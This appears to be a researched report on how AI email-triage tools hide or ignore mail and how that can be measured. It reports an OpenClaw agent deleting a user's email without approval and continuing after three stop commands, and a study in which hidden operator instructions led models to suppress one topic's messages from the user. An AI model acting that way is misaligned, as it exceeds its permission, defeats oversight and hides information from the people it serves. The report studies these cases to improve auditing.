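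Independent testers don't rely on complaints. Virus Bulletin, the security publication that polled its readers about spam folders, also tests filters by sending the same stream of legitimate mail and spam through several products and counting the legitimate messages each one blocks. This compares the products fairly, but the testers have to decide in advance which messages are legitimate, so gray mail causes the same difficulty as in the Hotmail experiment.

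Small tests also can't establish very low error rates. If a filter blocks none of 3,000 legitimate messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim of one mistake in a million, a tester would need about three million legitimate messages with no errors.

### What outsiders can count

Spam folders also let people outside a mail company test its filter. Before the 2020 US election, Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University opened Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts, signed up for candidates' mailing lists and counted which messages went to spam. They reported in 2022 that Gmail filtered a much larger share of Republican candidates' mail than of Democratic candidates' mail, while Outlook and Yahoo filtered a somewhat larger share of Democratic candidates' mail. The Republican National Committee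 complained to the Federal Election Commission and sued Google. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit that August. With the commission's approval, Google also ran a pilot program that let campaign mail bypass its usual spam filtering. The counts couldn't show why the filters treated the parties differently, since the parties may have used different mailing practices, or how much of the mail real subscribers wanted. But they gave regulators and a court something specific to examine. If the providers had silently deleted the messages, the researchers would have had trouble telling a filtered message from one that a campaign never sent.

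## What AI email tools let users see in 2026

AI tools that sort ordinary mail seldom offer anything like the spam folders that Hassan Iqbal's team searched. Most leave every message in the inbox and draw attention to a few, so users can open everything but can't tell which messages the software passed over.

The main features are these:

- AI Inbox, described in Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, is a separate page in Gmail that lists tasks and news drawn from recent mail.
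- Prioritize, described in Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, rates new messages in Outlook as high, normal or low priority.
- Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can also archive, delete or move mail in Outlook on command, according to Microsoft's instructions.
- Apple Mail sorts messages into the categories described in Apple's *Use categories in Mail on iCloud.com*. On a Mac, it can also show "Priority Messages" at the top of the inbox, according to Apple.
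- Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, can prepare a list of messages to delete, as in Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails*.

The table compares them using those help pages as of the month shown. "Not documented" means the answer isn't on the page.

| Tool | Does the original stay in the inbox? | Is there one list of what it left out? | Does it give a reason? | Can the user undo it, and for how long? | Do corrections change later decisions? |
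|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail AI Inbox (June 2026) | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Users can rate items; effect not documented |
| Outlook Prioritize (September 2026) | Yes | Yes, if the user sorts the inbox by priority | For important mail; otherwise not documented | Not documented | Yes, through written instructions |
| Copilot commands in Outlook (November 2026) | Not if Copilot archives, deletes or moves it | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
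| Apple Mail categories (August 2026) | Yes | Three lists, one for each lesser category | Not documented | Yes, with no time limit given | Yes, for all mail from that sender |
| Apple Priority Messages on Mac (May 2026) | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Claude in Chrome clean-up (March 2026) | Until the user approves its deletion | Yes, by sender, before deletion | The type of mail, and sometimes when the user last opened it | Before deletion; afterwards not documented | The user can edit the saved request; otherwise not documented |

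The table doesn't cover Yahoo Mail, the Gemini Spark agent that Google announced in May (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*), or the three assistants that Siegler uses (Meta Muse, ChatGPT Dots and Claude Duet). Their help pages have not been checked. Siegler doesn't mention any list of what the three assistants passed over.

### Views laid over an intact inbox

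AI Inbox has two parts. "Suggested to-dos" lists messages that call for action, such as a bill with its due date. "Topics to catch up on" summarizes other news, such as travel plans and purchases, that may be spread over several messages. Each item links to its source email, which stays in the ordinary inbox.

Users can check anything AI Inbox shows them, but they have to read the whole inbox to check what it leaves out. Google could mostly fix this problem by using the links it already has to list recent messages that no AI Inbox item links to.

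As of June 2026, AI Inbox covers only Gmail's Primary tab, so it excludes mail in other tabs, such as Social and Promotions. It also excludes mail that the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it doesn't support attachments or encrypted mail. If a message is missing, the user can't tell whether AI Inbox classified it as unimportant or never evaluated it.

Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) reviews AI Inbox after a few weeks' use. The feature picked out an email that the reviewer could easily have ignored, a warning about unauthorized parking from the reviewer's apartment complex with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". At other times its lists were nearly empty, and when the reviewer and a partner received the same emails, it sometimes highlighted them for only one of them.

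The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the same email can matter more to one person than to another, or one of them may have already opened it. According to an earlier report in Android Authority, Google treats reading, archiving or deleting an email as a sign that the user has looked at the task. That assumption is risky because someone may open a message on the bus and plan to deal with it later.

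The reviewer thought AI Inbox "probably filters out too much" and wanted to tell it which emails to always show. As of June, users could remove a to-do or rate an item, but Google's help page doesn't explain whether a rating affects later choices. Users can rate only the items AI Inbox shows them, so they can't use ratings to report omissions directly.

The "Mark all as read" button clears the unread updates in AI Inbox and also marks the emails they summarize as read in the ordinary inbox. If a summary left out a detail, the user loses the unread mark that might have led them to open the email and find it.

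The feature began with a small group of testers in January 2026. On October 16, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google was extending it to Workspace accounts. It was still limited to English-speaking users in the United States, and personal accounts needed a paid AI plan.

Google also seems to be working on a version of AI Inbox that acts on the tasks it finds. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that the Gmail app's code contains labels for such a feature, including "Needs your input" and "Ready for review". Google may never release it. If it does, users will be able to review what the AI did with a task, but only if AI Inbox listed that task.

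Outlook's Prioritize lets users see more. They can sort the inbox by priority, which groups the low-rated messages together, much like a spam folder. But the arrow that marks a low rating is off by default, so in an unsorted inbox these messages look the same as normal ones. Filtering for high priority hides both low-rated and normal messages.

When a user opens a message that Copilot rated highly, Outlook shows a few lines explaining why. Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025) found that Outlook stores this explanation with the message, so any version of the program can display it. Microsoft's help page doesn't mention explanations for low ratings, which would be more useful. Users can usually see for themselves why an important message matters, but if a hospital's message were rated low and labeled "automatic notification", the label would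 alert them to a possible mistake.

Microsoft also lists the kinds of mail that Copilot doesn't rate, including meeting invitations, encrypted messages, messages the sender marked as low importance and messages with very little text. A colleague's one-line "Call me before noon" may therefore get no rating.

Apple Mail sorts each message into Primary, Transactions, Updates or Promotions, so users know to look in the other three lists for anything that isn't in Primary. If a message in one of those three lists contains time-sensitive information, Mail also shows it in Primary, so a message in the wrong category can still reach the reader in time.

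### A school notice in three tools

Suppose a school emails parents on a Monday that the consent form for a class trip is due on Friday of the following week. A mailing service sends the notice under the subject "News from Year 4", and the deadline is in the fourth paragraph. One parent uses Gmail, another Outlook and a third Apple Mail on an iPhone, and all three apps classify the notice as unimportant.

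The Gmail parent sees nothing about the school's email in AI Inbox. The email is in the Primary tab or another tab, and a search for the school's name will find it, but nothing prompts the parent to search. If the school had put the deadline in an attached PDF, AI Inbox could have missed it even after classifying the email as important.

The Outlook parent's notice is in the inbox, probably unmarked. According to Practical 365, Prioritize works alongside Outlook's Focused and Other views, so the notice may be under "Other". Outlook replaces the first line of the email with a short summary, which may not mention the form. If the parent sorts by priority, the notice is in the low-priority group.

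On a phone, the Outlook parent may rely on the "priority view", which shows high-priority mail and mail that needs a reply, according to a 2025 Microsoft announcement. The notice about the form isn't there. Even if Copilot had rated it highly, it would have dropped out of the view by Thursday or Friday of the first week, because the view covers at most three days of mail. The form is due a week later.

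The Apple parent will probably find the notice under Updates, where Mail puts newsletters. By default, the number on the Mail icon counts only unread messages in Primary, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* as of October 2026, so a notice in Updates doesn't add to it. Cult of Mac explains that inside the app, a dot on a category's icon means it has new mail, and that tapping the selected category again brings back the full inbox.

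Mail groups the school's messages together under Updates, which makes the trip notice easier to find but also easier to dismiss. If the parent selects last week's newsletter to mark it as read, Mail selects everything in that category from the same sender, so the parent also marks the trip notice as read without having seen it.

The Apple parent has the best way to correct the mistake. Moving the school to Primary on iCloud.com moves all its current and future messages, including this one, but also its fundraising appeals. The Outlook parent can give Copilot an instruction such as "It's from my child's school", but Copilot will apply it only to later mail. The Gmail parent can't give AI Inbox a rule, if what the reviewer found in June is still true.

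### Archiving and deleting on command

All three parents still have the notice in their inboxes, but other features take mail out of the inbox. As of November 2026, an Outlook user can type "Archive all unread emails from Sarah today", and Copilot archives them immediately. It can also delete messages, move them to folders or mark them as junk. Microsoft's instructions don't mention a list of what Copilot has moved or a command to undo its changes.

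Copilot asks for confirmation only if a command affects more than five emails, so it asks before pinning six messages but not before deleting five. If the parent tells Copilot to delete the school's emails about a bake sale, and three emails mention the sale, including the trip notice, Copilot can delete all three without asking. It would be safer to base the rule on how hard an action is to reverse. Copilot could then pin or archive dozens of messages without asking, but would ask before deleting even one.

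Copilot can also create rules that sort incoming mail, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* (2026). The user makes one decision per rule and never sees a list of the messages the rule affects.

A rule can also keep Prioritize from working on some messages, because Copilot rates only mail that arrives in the inbox. If the parent asks for a rule that files the school's newsletters in a folder, Copilot will stop rating them. Users can ask Copilot to show their existing rules, which is worth doing now and then because ten rules take much less time to read than a folder full of mail.

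Independent services offer similar shortcuts. As of October 2026, Inbox Zero's *Automate and clean your inbox* advertises an assistant for Gmail and Outlook that labels every message with a category such as "Newsletter", "Notification" or "To Reply", which makes it easy to find mail of one kind. The service also shows people which emails they never read and lets them unsubscribe and archive with one click.

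Unsubscribing is riskier than archiving because users can't recover messages that were never sent. How often someone opens a newsletter is also a poor guide to whether they need it. A parent may skim the subject lines of the school's emails all year and open only the one about the trip.

### A list approved before deletion

In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude in Chrome to find promotional mail, newsletters unopened for at least three months and outdated notifications. It must skip anything from a real person or the user's company, and anything with an attachment. Claude finds 847 emails and asks before deleting them.

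Claude's list gives the number of emails from each sender, such as 45 from the retailer Target's loyalty program and 67 from the newsletter Morning Brew, which the user last opened four months ago. Claude also reports what it left alone, including 34 emails with attachments. The user can then keep the emails from some senders and delete the rest.

Of these tools, this one is the most like a quarantine digest, but it's safer in one respect. If a user ignores Claude's list, the messages on it stay in the inbox and only add clutter, whereas messages in an ignored digest eventually expire.

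But unlike a digest, the list has no subject lines. Anthropic's example covers 847 emails in 14 lines. Three of those lines, covering 285 emails or about a third of the total, group senders together without naming them all.

The school's notice could easily end up in a group like that. It comes from an automated sender and has no attachment, and the parent may not have opened the school's newsletter for months. The parent would see only a number and have no reason to object.

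Few people would read 847 subject lines, so Claude could instead name every sender and then separately list the few messages that contain a future date or a request for a reply. A user can ask for this in the original instructions. Claude can also run a saved request on a schedule, and a weekly list would be short enough to include more detail.

Anthropic's page doesn't explain how to recover mail once the user has approved its deletion. If Claude uses Gmail's ordinary delete button, the mail should stay in the trash for the usual 30 days. Archiving would be safer. Neowin's *Copilot in Outlook gets superpowers that enable automatic management of inbox* reports that Copilot can recommend emails to archive when someone returns from vacation.

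Approval in advance protects people only if the agent waits for their answer, which an agent called OpenClaw failed to do in one case.

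## Measuring the mail an AI assistant wrongly ignores

Even an agent that always waits for approval can miss a message that needed an answer, and its user can't easily tell how often this happens. Blake Barnes of Google told Fortune (2026) that the company relies heavily on "evals", or sets of test cases, to check its AI. But users can't see how the AI would perform on such tests with their own mail.

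One of the few detailed counts of wrongly ignored mail comes from a single person's inbox. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, tested eleven systems on the same 231 emails in October and published corrected results in November.

### One inbox and three decisions

Lucca, an independent researcher in Trento, Italy, studied Foyer, an email agent that its owner uses every day. Foyer makes three yes-or-no decisions about each message:

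- whether it needs a reply, in which case Foyer drafts one;
- whether it needs action within 48 hours, in which case Foyer creates a task;
- whether it is noise, in which case Foyer ignores it and keeps it only as background.

Foyer also stored a type for each message, such as "request" or "newsletter", assigned by keyword rules and an earlier AI model. Only 28 percent of these types were right on the test emails, while labeling every message an "update" would have been right for 57 percent. Foyer had always displayed the types, but nobody noticed how often they were wrong until someone counted the errors.

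For the test, Lucca drew emails in Italian and English from every stored type, so that common types wouldn't leave too little room for rare ones. The systems received at most 1,500 characters of each message, so none of them could have caught a deadline further down. The owner labeled the emails, mostly by confirming or correcting labels that AI models had proposed. By these labels, 119 messages were noise, 68 needed a reply or a task, and 44 belonged in the inbox but called for no action.

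The eleven systems were Foyer's stored types, three general language models, six "typed decision models" (which choose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text), and a simple classifier that weighs the words and word pairs in a message. Only the classifier learned from the owner's labels. Lucca split the emails into five groups, keeping each conversation within one group, and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four.

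### Accuracy hides the costly mistakes

Lucca then worked out what Foyer would do with each system's answers. If a system labeled a message as noise, Foyer would ignore the message, regardless of the system's answers about replies and tasks. The table shows the results for five of the systems. Nimble, Jev and Tev1 are typed decision models, and Gemma is a general language model from Google.

| System | Right about noise | Needed action but ignored (of 68) | Noise left in inbox (of 119) | Useless tasks | Useless drafts |
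|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 90% | 12 (18%) | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Nimble v4-max | 86% | 8 (12%) | 19 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81% | 3 (4%) | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| Jev | 78% | 3 (4%) | 43 | 17 | 23 |
| Tev1 0.8B | 63% | 25 (37%) | 40 | 11 | 9 |

The classifier was the most accurate at spotting noise, but an accuracy score counts ignoring a wanted message and leaving noise in the inbox as equal mistakes. The classifier ignored four times as many important messages as Gemma. It made roughly 23 mistakes about noise, and 19 were wanted messages it ignored. Gemma made roughly 44, but 40 were noise it left in the inbox, where the owner could see and dismiss it.

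These rates are rough because they are based on only 68 important messages. By a standard calculation, the classifier's true rate of wrongly ignored mail on similar messages could be from 10 to 28 percent, and Gemma's from 1.5 to 12 percent.

### What a missed email costs

To compare the systems, Lucca adds up the cost of their mistakes:

L(c) = c·m + t + 0.5d + u·n

- m is the number of messages that needed a reply or a task but that the system ignored;
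- t is the number of tasks it created for messages that needed none;
- d is the number of drafts it prepared for messages that needed none;
- n is the number of noise messages it left in the inbox;
- c is the cost of one missed message;
- u is the cost of one noise message in the inbox, which Lucca sets at 1.

The unit is the bother of dismissing one useless task, and a useless draft costs half as much. The owner chooses c, which does the same job as λ in the earlier calculation for spam. If a missed message is as bad as ten useless tasks, c is 10, and the costs are:

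- classifier: 10 × 12 + 2 + 0.5 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 120 + 2 + 3.5 + 4 = 129.5
- Gemma: 10 × 3 + 19 + 0.5 × 21 + 1 × 40 = 30 + 19 + 10.5 + 40 = 99.5

Gemma's total loss is lower at this value of c. The classifier's loss is 12c + 9.5 and Gemma's is 3c + 69.5, so the two are equal when c is about 6.7. The owner is better off with Gemma when c is above that and with the classifier when c is below it, since the classifier keeps the inbox tidy but misses more.

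The classifier gives each message a probability of being noise, and the designer can also make Foyer more cautious by raising the probability at which it ignores a message. The earlier formula for spam would put that threshold at about 91 percent when c is 10, but the classifier's probabilities are too unreliable to use it. When it classified messages by type, for example, its average confidence was 32 percent, though it was right 79 percent of the time. Lucca therefore tried different thresholds on the training emails and kept the one that gave the lowest L(10).

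This cut the classifier's wrongly ignored messages from 12 to 7 and its cost from 129.5 to 109.5. But the noise left in the inbox rose from 4 messages to 33, or about six more noise messages for each important message saved. With this version included, the original classifier has the lowest cost up to a c of 6, the cautious one from 6 to 7.5, and Gemma above 7.5.

If Foyer took no action, the inbox would contain all 119 noise messages, for a penalty of 119 whatever the value of c. When c is 10, that is better than both the original classifier and Nimble, which has a penalty of 136.5. Once c passes 16.5, it is better than Gemma too. Many people would surely rather dismiss 17 useless tasks than miss a message about a medical appointment. For them, none of these systems should ignore mail unless someone checks what it ignored. The formula doesn't count the benefit of useful drafts and tasks,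 but an assistant could produce those without ignoring anything.

### When two decisions conflict

Because each system answers the three questions separately, its answers can contradict each other. For example, it may label a message as noise and also as needing a reply. At least one of those labels is wrong, so the contradiction is a sign of error that takes no extra work to detect.

The method of asking narrow questions and combining the answers in ordinary code comes from Li, Krishnan and Padman's *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026). They tested seventeen fast decision systems and a slower reasoning model on the choices that AI agents face, and asked each one about the facts of the situation. Most wrong actions followed a correct reading of the facts. When the facts determined the right action, code that combined the models' own answers corrected the mistake.

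Lucca tried three rules for conflicts. Under the first, Foyer ignores the message. Under the second, it drafts the reply or creates the task. Under the third, it only flags the message to the owner, with a penalty of half a unit per flag. The table gives the results for the original classifier.

| Rule for conflicts | Needed action but ignored | Useless tasks | Messages flagged | L(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
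| Ignore | 12 | 2 | 0 | 129.5 |
| Act | 9 | 4 | 0 | 103.5 |
| Flag to the owner | 9 | 2 | 5 | 104 |

Three of the five flagged messages needed action, so they were well worth reading. Acting on the conflicts has about the same cost as flagging them, but it creates two useless tasks. If the classifier also uses the cautious threshold, flagging four messages reduces its misses from 7 to 4 and its cost to 82.5, well below Gemma's.

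Flagging conflicting answers caught no mail that the stronger models had wrongly ignored. Gemma had two conflicts, and Nimble and Jev had four each, but none of those messages needed action. When these models wrongly marked a message as noise, they also marked it as needing no reply or task, so there was no conflict to flag. An assistant that rarely contradicts itself may still be wrong, so its designer needs another way to find the mistakes.

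One option is to quarantine messages that the system classifies with low confidence, instead of those for which its outputs contradict each other. As a rough illustration, suppose Foyer put messages that fall between the classifier's two thresholds in a "doubtful" folder. The folder would contain about 29 noise messages, 5 that needed action and up to 7 other wanted messages. About one message in seven or eight would need action, compared with three in five of the flagged ones. The owner would have to read more, but would recover five important messages instead of three.

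Checking more priority levels catches more mistakes, but reviewers soon have to read most of the mail. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) shows this with software bug reports. One model missed 64 percent of the critical reports, usually by rating them one level too low. People who reviewed everything in the top two levels would see 95 percent of the critical reports, but they would have to read 57 percent of all reports in the test, and about 74 percent in a more realistic mix.

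Unlike a spam quarantine, a doubtful folder can be inside the mailbox. A short section at the top of the inbox would let the owner see the messages without having to look for them.

### What is in the ignored pile

The published figures also allow an estimate of what mail each system ignored. The classifier left 4 of the 119 noise messages in the inbox, so it ignored the other 115. Its other 19 mistakes about noise were wanted messages that it ignored, 12 of which needed action. The table shows the same calculation for two other systems.

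| System | Noise ignored | Needed action | Other wanted mail | Total ignored | Share that needed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 115 | 12 | 7 | 134 | 9.0% |
| Nimble v4-max | 100 | 8 | 6 | 114 | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79 | 3 | 1 | 83 | 3.6% |

If all wanted mail counts, the shares are about 14, 12 and 5 percent. These estimates depend on the owner's labels and assume that each system's accuracy and action counts come from the same answers.

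In the Eurecom quarantines, recipients approved 1.3 percent of the held messages, or about one in 77. In the piles above, one message in 11 to 28 needed action. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the quarantine figure is a minimum, while the owner labeled every message in the test. Still, it makes sense that a larger share of an AI assistant's pile needs action, since the spam filter has already removed most of the obvious junk.

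The share of ignored messages that needed action also depends on the mix of mail, as it does for spam. In the test, 29 percent of all messages needed action, partly because of how Lucca chose them. A hypothetical inbox of 1,000 messages might have 50 that need action, 50 other wanted messages and 900 that are noise. At the test's error rates, the classifier would ignore about 887 messages, including about 9 that needed action, or one in 100. Gemma would ignore about 601, including about 2 that needed action, or one in 270. In an inbox full of newsletters, the ignored pile would be about as tedious to check as a spam quarantine.

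Anyone who publishes a test of AI triage should therefore report both the share of important messages that the system ignored and the share of ignored messages that were important. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) does this for a system that sorts security alerts. The system missed 3.1 percent of the attacks, and 99.3 percent of the alerts it dismissed were harmless. Both figures reflect the same seven missed attacks among 1,247 alerts.

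### When checking pays

Suppose the owner checks the whole ignored pile in time to act and recognizes 80 percent of the important messages, at a cost of a tenth of a unit per line. The table shows the total cost for the 231 test emails, including the cost of checking.

| | No checking, c = 10 | Checking, c = 10 | No checking, c = 50 | Checking, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 129.5 | 46.9 | 609.5 | 142.9 |
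| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5 | 83.8 | 219.5 | 107.8 |
| Ignore nothing | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |

When c is 10, checking makes the classifier the better choice. It ignores more of the important mail than Gemma does, but the owner recovers most of it and has a much cleaner inbox. When c is 50, ignoring mail is worthwhile only if the owner uses Gemma and checks.

Checking is harder to justify in the invented inbox full of newsletters. Reading Gemma's pile would take the owner about 60 units and recover fewer than two important messages, which is worthwhile only if c is above about 34. Grouping the newsletters by sender, so the owner could check a dozen at a glance, would help more than a slightly better model.

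After the first two rounds of labeling, Foyer's developer replaced the keyword rules with a language model. In the next six days, Foyer processed 129 emails and ignored 63 of them. If between 3.6 and 9 percent of those 63 needed action, the owner missed two to six important messages. Skimming about ten subject lines a day seems worth the effort to recover most of them.

### One inbox and disputed labels

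These results come from one person's mail. Another inbox would have a different owner, different senders and a different mix of noise, and the classifier would have to learn all of it again. None of the cost differences among the leading systems was statistically significant on the 231 emails. When c is 10, the cautious classifier's cost was 10 units higher than Gemma's, but the margin of error ranged from 57 units lower to 81 units higher.

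Results were mixed on a larger set of 722 emails, which included the original 231. Lucca chose many of the new messages because the AI models seemed likely to get them wrong, which probably favored the classifier. The reviewer also saw the classifier's suggestions first. Gemma again ignored only 3 of 120 important messages, compared with 28 for the original classifier and 13 for the cautious one. But Gemma also left 225 noise messages in the inbox and created 77 useless tasks, so the cautious classifier performed best overall whenever c was above 4.

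The labels are a more basic problem. The owner mostly reviewed labels that AI models had proposed, and people tend to accept a suggestion that looks reasonable. In the first round, 110 of 115 proposed message types survived the review. To test the labels, two other people labeled 60 of the emails without seeing any suggestions. Lucca measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree:

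| Question | First annotator and owner | Second annotator and owner | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Is it noise? | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Does it need a reply? | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The annotators and the owner agreed on which messages needed a reply only slightly more than would be expected by chance. The owner's labels marked 18 of the 60 emails as needing one, while each annotator chose only 5. By the annotators' standard, far fewer than 68 of the 231 emails would have needed action, and the rates of wrongly ignored mail could be quite different.

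Ranking mail by importance is harder than catching spam because "users disagree on what is important", according to a 2010 paper on Gmail's Priority Inbox quoted by Wiggins, who also built a classifier for personal email. An outsider can't know, for example, that an inbox's owner always answers a certain cousin. The owner's opinion is therefore the right standard for the assistant, but it would be more convincing if the owner had labeled the messages without seeing suggestions. Anyone can run a small version of this test by picking 50 ignored messages at random and deciding which needed action before looking at the assistant's reasons.

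The systems in the test are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. Those models still wouldn't know about the cousin unless someone told them or they could see the owner's past replies. Email companies also may not use the best models for every message. Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimate in *Argo* (2026) that labeling mail with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, would cost a large provider $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Their own system cuts the cost about 150-fold by using small models and a classifier much like the one Foyer's owner trained.

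### Other tests from 2026

In *Argo*, too, a system can score well while missing mail that needs attention. The labels include "needs reply" and "needs action", but GPT-4.1 supplied the answers that count as correct. If GPT-4.1 overlooks a message that the recipient would have answered, a cheaper system that also overlooks it is scored as correct. The test is reasonable for Ray and colleagues' goal of matching GPT-4.1 at a lower price, but to measure wrongly ignored mail, they would need labels from the people who received it.

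Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied a more troubling cause of missed mail. They asked six models to sort inboxes of 20 messages for a product manager. Hidden instructions, of the kind a company can add to an assistant, discouraged the models from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers compared how often each model failed to show the user important messages on that topic versus other topics.

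Claude Opus 4.7 treated the topics equally in nearly every test, and GPT-5.5 came close. Under the most permissive instructions, the other four models failed to show important messages on the discouraged topic 25 to 72 percentage points more often than other important messages. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, and its gap was still about 20 points under instructions never to let the topic affect its decisions.

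These are differences between topics, not overall rates of missed mail, but they matter when measuring those rates because an assistant can miss little mail on average and still hide most of the complaints about one product. Testers should therefore count ignored messages by topic and sender, and a user's list of ignored mail should let the user easily do the same.

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could finish whole jobs. The Microsoft researchers gave eight AI models 206 tasks in an invented office mailbox of 65 messages, with a calendar, contacts and a to-do list. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5 percent of the tasks, although 99.7 percent of its individual commands ran without an error. About a quarter of the tasks required tools or user data that the test didn't supply, but excluding them lowers Claude's score to 28.3 percent. Each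 model attempted each task only once, and newer models would probably do better.

The score is the share of tasks completed, so it can't be converted into a share of messages missed. But one failed task did involve triage. The agent had to sort unread mail into folders, starting with automated messages, then important ones, then the rest, and report how many it had moved. It issued 29 commands, created the same three folders twice and reached its limit of 15 steps before it finished. The test mailbox didn't fully reflect the agent's changes, which may have confused it. The result still passed all six automatic checks, and the agent failed only because an AI judge found the job incomplete.

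## Keeping a record that does not depend on the agent

In the failed EmailBench task, the agent had to sort the mail and then report how many messages it had moved. To check that number, a user would need a source other than the agent. Spam filter users have one, because the mail server stores and lists the messages the filter holds.

### Why a spam folder survives the filter's mistakes

A spam folder relies on the server to store and list every message the filter holds, including those the filter misclassified. If the filter mistakes the clinic's message for advertising, the server moves it to the spam folder, where the patient can still see it among the real advertising.

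Servers refuse or delete some mail, and some digests leave out whole categories, but an administrator can look up most of these exceptions in the settings.

The assumption fails when the same agent sorts the mail and reports on its sorting. Suppose the agent mistakes the clinic's message for advertising and archives it. The mistake that removes the message from the inbox also keeps it out of the evening report, where the agent writes only that it archived 14 promotional emails and found nothing urgent.

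The chance that an important message disappears from view is:

chance that the agent wrongly sets it aside × chance that the report then leaves it out

Suppose the agent wrongly sets aside 10 percent of important messages. If a separate program writes the report and independently misses 10 percent of those, 1 percent of important messages disappear. If the agent writes the report itself, close to 10 percent disappear, because it will leave out nearly all the messages it has already classified as unimportant. If the report is a plain list of everything the agent set aside, none disappear, but the patient still has to read the list.

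Asking a model to check its own work may not help much, because the stronger models in Lucca's test gave consistent answers about the important messages they wrongly ignored.

### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted email that its user, Summer Yue, had told it to leave alone. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets an AI model run commands on a person's computer. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend.

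Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", and it had worked well. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

By Yue's account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction". When a conversation gets too long for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Yue wrote that her instruction got lost in this process.

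Willison describes a screenshot of what followed. OpenClaw ran one command after another, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its own "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

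TechBriefly (2026) puts the number of deleted emails at more than 200, but Yue's quoted posts give no figure. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces a message in which OpenClaw uses the word "hundreds" for trashed and archived mail together. Nobody seems to have published a count taken from the mailbox itself.

In the same exchange, Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her rule about approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation that compaction had erased the rule, but her question restated the rule, and the model could have answered this way without keeping any trace of the original. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is so easily shaped by the question that it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

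Yue wasn't sure of the full cause either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed something.

She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Those weeks couldn't have warned her about compaction if the test inbox was too small to trigger it. A better test would use the real inbox, with the agent unable to change anything.

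### Whether Yue could get the messages back

She could probably recover the emails, at least for a month. The commands in the screenshot moved them to the trash, and OpenClaw's message also mentions trashing and archiving. For accounts managed by an organization, administrators have another 25 days to restore messages after the usual 30 days in the trash, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

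Neither Yue's quoted posts nor the news reports mention whether she restored anything. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, calls the incident "data loss", while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The evidence suggests that the damage would take some time to repair but was not permanent.

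The damage could easily have been permanent. OpenClaw was using a command-line program called gog. As of January 2026, gogcli (2026), the program's documentation, listed full mailbox access as the default permission and included a command to delete messages in batches. Gmail's batch deletion skips the trash and can permanently delete up to 1,000 messages in one request, according to a guide by the engineer Qasim Muhammad. If Yue had granted the default permission, her mail stayed recoverable only because of the command the agent chose.

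### An assistant that plays down one topic

Yue could watch OpenClaw delete her mail, but an assistant can also hide messages without the user noticing. This happened in an experiment by Zaman and colleagues, where hidden instructions discouraged models from passing on mail about one topic.

The researchers ran the inbox test 180 times on each of the six models, for a total of 1,080 runs. The model had to choose one action for every message: forward it to the product manager, flag it as urgent, archive it or draft a reply. In each run, two, five or eight of the 20 messages were about the discouraged topic, which was either billing complaints or a competitor's product.

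The "suppression rate" is the share of important messages on the discouraged topic that the model failed to show the manager, minus the same share for other topics. If an inbox contains 5 important billing complaints and 10 other important messages, and the model archives 4 of the complaints and 1 of the others, its suppression rate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A careless model that archives half of each has a rate of 0, because it treats both topics equally badly. Drafting a reply to a message that the manager should have seen also counts as failing to show it, which makes sense because a complaint that the model answers alone may never reach the manager.

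The hidden instructions came in five versions, ranging from one that forbade the model to let the topic affect its choices to one that explicitly allowed it. Under the most permissive version, the rates ranged from about zero to 0.72, averaged over 36 runs per model. The version had about six times as much effect as the number of messages on the topic.

Models released since the experiment may behave differently. The experiment also used only one wording for each version and didn't measure whether the models recognized they were being tested. Still, it shows that some assistants will hide mail from the person they work for if the company that runs them suggests it.

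The researchers could measure this because each choice was a command that their software logged. A simple program scored the log against the correct answers, so the result didn't depend on any model's description of its own work.

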